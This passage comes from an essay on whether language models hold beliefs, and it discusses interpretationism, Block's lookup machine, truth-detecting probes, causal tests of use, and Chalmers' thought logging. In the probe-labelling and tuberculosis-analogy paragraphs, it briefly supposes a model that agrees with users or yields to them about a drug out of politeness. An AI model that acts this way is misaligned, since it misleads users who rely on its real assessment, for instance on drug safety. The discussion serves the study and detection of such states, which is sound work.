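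He supports this by asking what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has the same dispositions but a different internal architecture. We could say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. But we would soon need a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and would use it far more than the other two, because we usually care about what people will do and feel and seldom about their architecture.

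Since Schwitzgebel includes feelings and inner speech among the dispositions, he thinks a system without consciousness is at best a borderline believer. For such systems he proposes "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour. A model believes* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, rarely denies it or anything that obviously follows from it, uses it in drawing conclusions, and keeps to it unless it gets new evidence. In March 2025 he judged that models met this standard for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but not in general. For example, when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said iron and then, in the same answer, cobalt. More consistent models will have more beliefs*, and Schwitzgebel expects people will eventually forget the asterisk and just call them beliefs.

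Shevlin suggests that belief may be easier to attribute to a machine than some other mental states because belief and desire are comparatively "shallow" concepts. Shevlin calls a concept "deep" if it includes something about how the mind does a task, as the concept of mental imagery does. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they can do tasks that others do by rotating an image in their minds. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Similarly, "swim" is deeper than "fly", since we say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim.

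Shevlin proposes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with states that resemble beliefs and desires to some degree and in some respects. We could then say, for example, that a model's opinion of amantadine guides its recommendations well but doesn't carry over from one conversation to the next. This gives more information than a yes or no, but it also makes the proposal harder to refute, because almost any system will resemble a believer in some respect.

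### The charge that prediction is cheap

Critics reply that if successful prediction were enough for belief, far too many things would have beliefs. A thermostat behaves as if it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966, followed simple rules to turn users' statements back into questions, and it fooled some of them. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation and just looks each one up. De Wynter's 2026 example was a set of logic gates built in the strategy game *Age of Empires II*. Enough logic gates can carry out any computation, including a language model's, so if the model has beliefs, it seems the game could have them too.

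DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026) that interpretationism attributes mental states too widely, since it implies that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat. DeVita accepts that such explanations can account for behaviour but doubts that they are accurate, because Deep Blue may just be processing data about positions rather than pondering moves. Words like "know" and "want" also normally refer to states of living minds and brains, so applying them to machines invites confusion.

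An interpretationist can exclude many of these examples by requiring an attribution to make new predictions and to describe the behaviour more briefly than any simple rule that doesn't mention beliefs, as Dennett's account of real patterns suggests.

| System | Best simple rival | Do beliefs add predictive power? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | "It heats the room below 20 degrees" | No |
| ELIZA | A short list of rules for rephrasing sentences | No |
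| One logic gate in *Age of Empires II* | A table of its inputs and outputs | No |
| Robot vacuum | "It turns when it hits something" | Only if it does more than this, such as plan a route from a map |
| Deep Blue | None that a player could use during a game | Yes |
| *Age of Empires II* gates running a whole language model | None | Yes |
| Block's machine | None, since its list of replies is astronomically long | Yes |

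Interpretationists can accept that Deep Blue has beliefs, all of them about chess. DeVita's objection to this case assumes that a machine can't ponder moves by processing data about positions, which is part of what is in dispute. The risk of confusion is a reason to use mental terms carefully, but it doesn't show that the attributions are false.

People who rely on prediction to attribute beliefs should also accept that a video game running a whole language model has whatever beliefs the model has. The game would give the same answers by the same computation, though far too slowly to be useful. They have no special problem with the seemingly absurd conclusion that a video game could believe something about amantadine, because a realist who looks for the right internal organisation would find the same organisation in both systems.

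Block's machine is a harder case for interpretationism. It would talk exactly as a person does, so attributing beliefs to it would predict its replies well. But it never works anything out, because every reply is stored in advance. An interpretationist can insist that the machine has beliefs, or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour. The second option concedes something to the realist.

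Actual language models can't store a reply to every possible message. Even if each word in a message could be only one of two words, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible messages of 100 words. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B, at 16 bits each, hold about 10¹² bits, far too few to store even a one-bit reply to each message. Millière and Buckner add that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

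DeVita instead proposes replacing psychological terms with diagrams called cognitive graphs. A "K-state", the counterpart of knowledge, links a query to a store of information and then to an output. A "B-state", the counterpart of belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. The new terms have fewer misleading associations, but they rule out even fewer systems than interpretationism does. Block's machine, for example, has queries, a store and outputs, so it fits the diagram of a K-state.

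### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A realist would exclude Block's machine by examining how it works. Grzankowski and colleagues call an internal state that meets Fodor's conditions for belief an "F-belief". They suggest that an F-belief would be a genuine mental state even if human belief involves more, such as self-awareness.

In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain them roughly as follows:

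- Accuracy: the states are mostly true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they fit together, so the model doesn't represent both a claim and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: they occur across subjects, so a method that identifies them in medicine also works in geography.
- Use: the model relies on them in producing its output.

Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. They give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h, and label each list "true" or "false". A simple probe then computes

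P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until these probabilities match the labels. The model itself doesn't change, and the probe never receives the sentences. If the probe goes on to label new sentences correctly, the activations must contain information that separates true sentences from false ones.

Early probes were worse at detecting truth than they seemed. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes did worse than chance, as we would expect if they ignored the word "not". A probe that ignores "not" gives a statement and its negation the same label, so if it is right about 90% of the statements, it will be right about only 10% of their negations. Such a probe may have learned to recognise something that merely accompanied truth in its training data,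 such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

Bürger and colleagues later found a pattern that could explain the failure. According to Friedman and Duede, they identified two directions in models' activations, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, the relevant part of the activation is

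h = t × (G + s × N),

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, G is the general direction and N is the one that depends on negation. A probe that trains only on affirmative statements will learn the direction G + N. It then gives a true negated statement the score

(G + N)·(G − N) = |G|² − |N|².

This is negative if N is longer than G, so the probe will classify true negations as false. Training on both kinds of statement lets the probe isolate G.

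Probes have improved since then. Friedman and Duede cite evidence that, in large enough models, a truth direction found with one set of statements also works for others, and that shifting activations along it changes whether the model treats a statement as true. They take this to support accuracy and uniformity, though they report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about use unclear. In 2025 Slocum and colleagues used probes on implanted beliefs, and in 2026 Ahmad and colleagues used one on translated claims.

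Even a very accurate probe may track something other than truth. Friedman and Duede point out that "true", "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts" apply to many of the same sentences, so a probe for one could be mistaken for a probe for another. The choice of concept can also greatly affect the results. Researchers who probed a model trained on the board game Othello got very different results when they classified the squares by colour than when they classified them as "mine" or "yours".

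### Information, use and error

A successful probe shows that a model contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner explain how to test for use with an example from grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. A model might get this right by representing whether the subject is singular or plural.

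Researchers first train a probe to detect from the model's activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and check that it works on new sentences. They then erase that information and leave everything else unchanged. If the model starts predicting the wrong verb forms, it had been using the information. Lasri and colleagues found this effect in a 2022 experiment.

Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe shows that it had represented the subject as plural. If we shift the activations towards "singular" and the model then writes the correct verb, we have evidence that it got the verb wrong because it had misrepresented the subject.

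Errors matter because a state represents something only if it can be wrong. If a state were about whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that a state is about what it has the function of detecting, where the function comes from evolution or, for a language model, from training.

Researchers could run the same tests on a model's belief about amantadine. They would look for a state that indicates whether the drug is safe for a given patient, alter it, and see whether the model's warnings, risk estimates and prescriptions change together while its answers about the drug's price stay the same. When the model recommends amantadine to someone the drug would harm, they would check whether the state indicated "safe" and whether correcting it also corrected the recommendation. Block's machine would fail these tests because it stores each reply separately and has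 no single state that affects them all.

### Logging a model's thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers should try to find a system's propositional attitudes and not just its concepts. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the attitude, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants to start a war. To avoid disputes about minds, Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, because it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature.

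The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, in which a program keeps a running list of another system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The program would then have to record only the active or most important attitudes.

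No existing method comes close to this. Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it will then tell people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it won't name the Eiffel Tower when asked which tower is in Rome, and the method changes only one fact at a time.

Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They describe a model's activations using a few features from a very large set, and people can interpret many of these features. One autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept talking about the bridge. But most features seem to correspond to concepts, so a log of them would be more like a list of topics than beliefs.

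A method by Feng and colleagues identifies which concepts belong together. For example, it can pick out the names and countries in a text and match them, showing that the model represents Greg as living in Italy. Researchers still have to specify the types of fact in advance. Probes also work mainly for states like belief, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences and sometimes mentions goals, but it isn't a reliable record.

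### Why internal methods need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that none of these methods can identify a belief without evidence from behaviour. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, that is, treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A doctor who thinks a patient's kidneys are probably healthy may still choose a dose as if they were damaged, to be safe. An acceptance can guide behaviour, fit with other states and occur in many subjects, so it could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to raise the stakes without changing the evidence, which may change an acceptance but should not change a belief.

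The labels used to train a probe raise a similar problem. If researchers label sentences according to the facts, the probe will learn to track truth. When the probe's output doesn't match the facts, they can't tell from the probe alone whether the model has a false belief or the probe is wrong. If they use the model's own answers as labels, the probe will track whatever makes the model say yes, which may include a tendency to agree with the user. They can separate these possibilities only by observing what the model does in different situations.

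According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that evidence from a model's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Friedman and Duede think such evidence is valuable once behaviour has suggested what to look for. They draw an analogy with research on electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Scientists had been applying signals to the whole fish, but they learned from watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied those instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

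A realist can accept that we need to observe behaviour to identify a model's beliefs, and still deny that the beliefs consist of behaviour. Doctors needed to observe symptoms to find out which bacterium causes tuberculosis, but the disease doesn't consist of coughing. Internal evidence can also settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model that gives in to a user about a drug has changed its assessment or is only being polite.

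### What fixes the content

Fodor asks what makes a state about one thing and not another. A model's state might be about how safe amantadine is, or only about how favourably people describe it. Chalmers divides most theories of content into those based on information (what a state correlates with) and those based on use (what it makes the system do). He notes that information-based theories work well for perception and use-based theories work better for abstract concepts such as democracy, so philosophers increasingly combine them. Experiments inside a model can provide evidence of both correlation and use.

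Researchers might also test Fodor's theory, on which a thought is about dogs if other things, such as blows to the head, can cause it only because dogs can. Nobody can break the link between dogs and a person's thoughts to see whether the other causes still work. But if evidence of harm and praise both affect a state in a language model, researchers could train one copy so that evidence of harm no longer affects the state, and another so that praise no longer does. If praise stops affecting the state in the first copy but harm still affects it in the second, Fodor's theory implies that the state is about harm. The training might also disturb other connections, so the experiment would need careful controls.

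Experiments on the model's internals alone can't settle the matter, because the relabelling argument applies to activations as well as answers. Every internal experiment could give the same result for two models whose training differed only in a swap of "rain" and "wind". The models would differ in how their words are connected to the weather, which depends on the people who wrote the text. Chalmers therefore suggests that an interpreter should also use facts about a system's environment, or else use descriptions that don't depend on those facts, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

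Millière and Buckner discuss how post-training that rewards factually accurate answers could select internal states because they track the facts, which would give those states the function of doing so. In the amantadine case, if raters checked answers against trial results, the model's state may have the function of tracking how safe the drug is. If they only judged whether an answer sounded well informed, its function may be to track what sounds safe.
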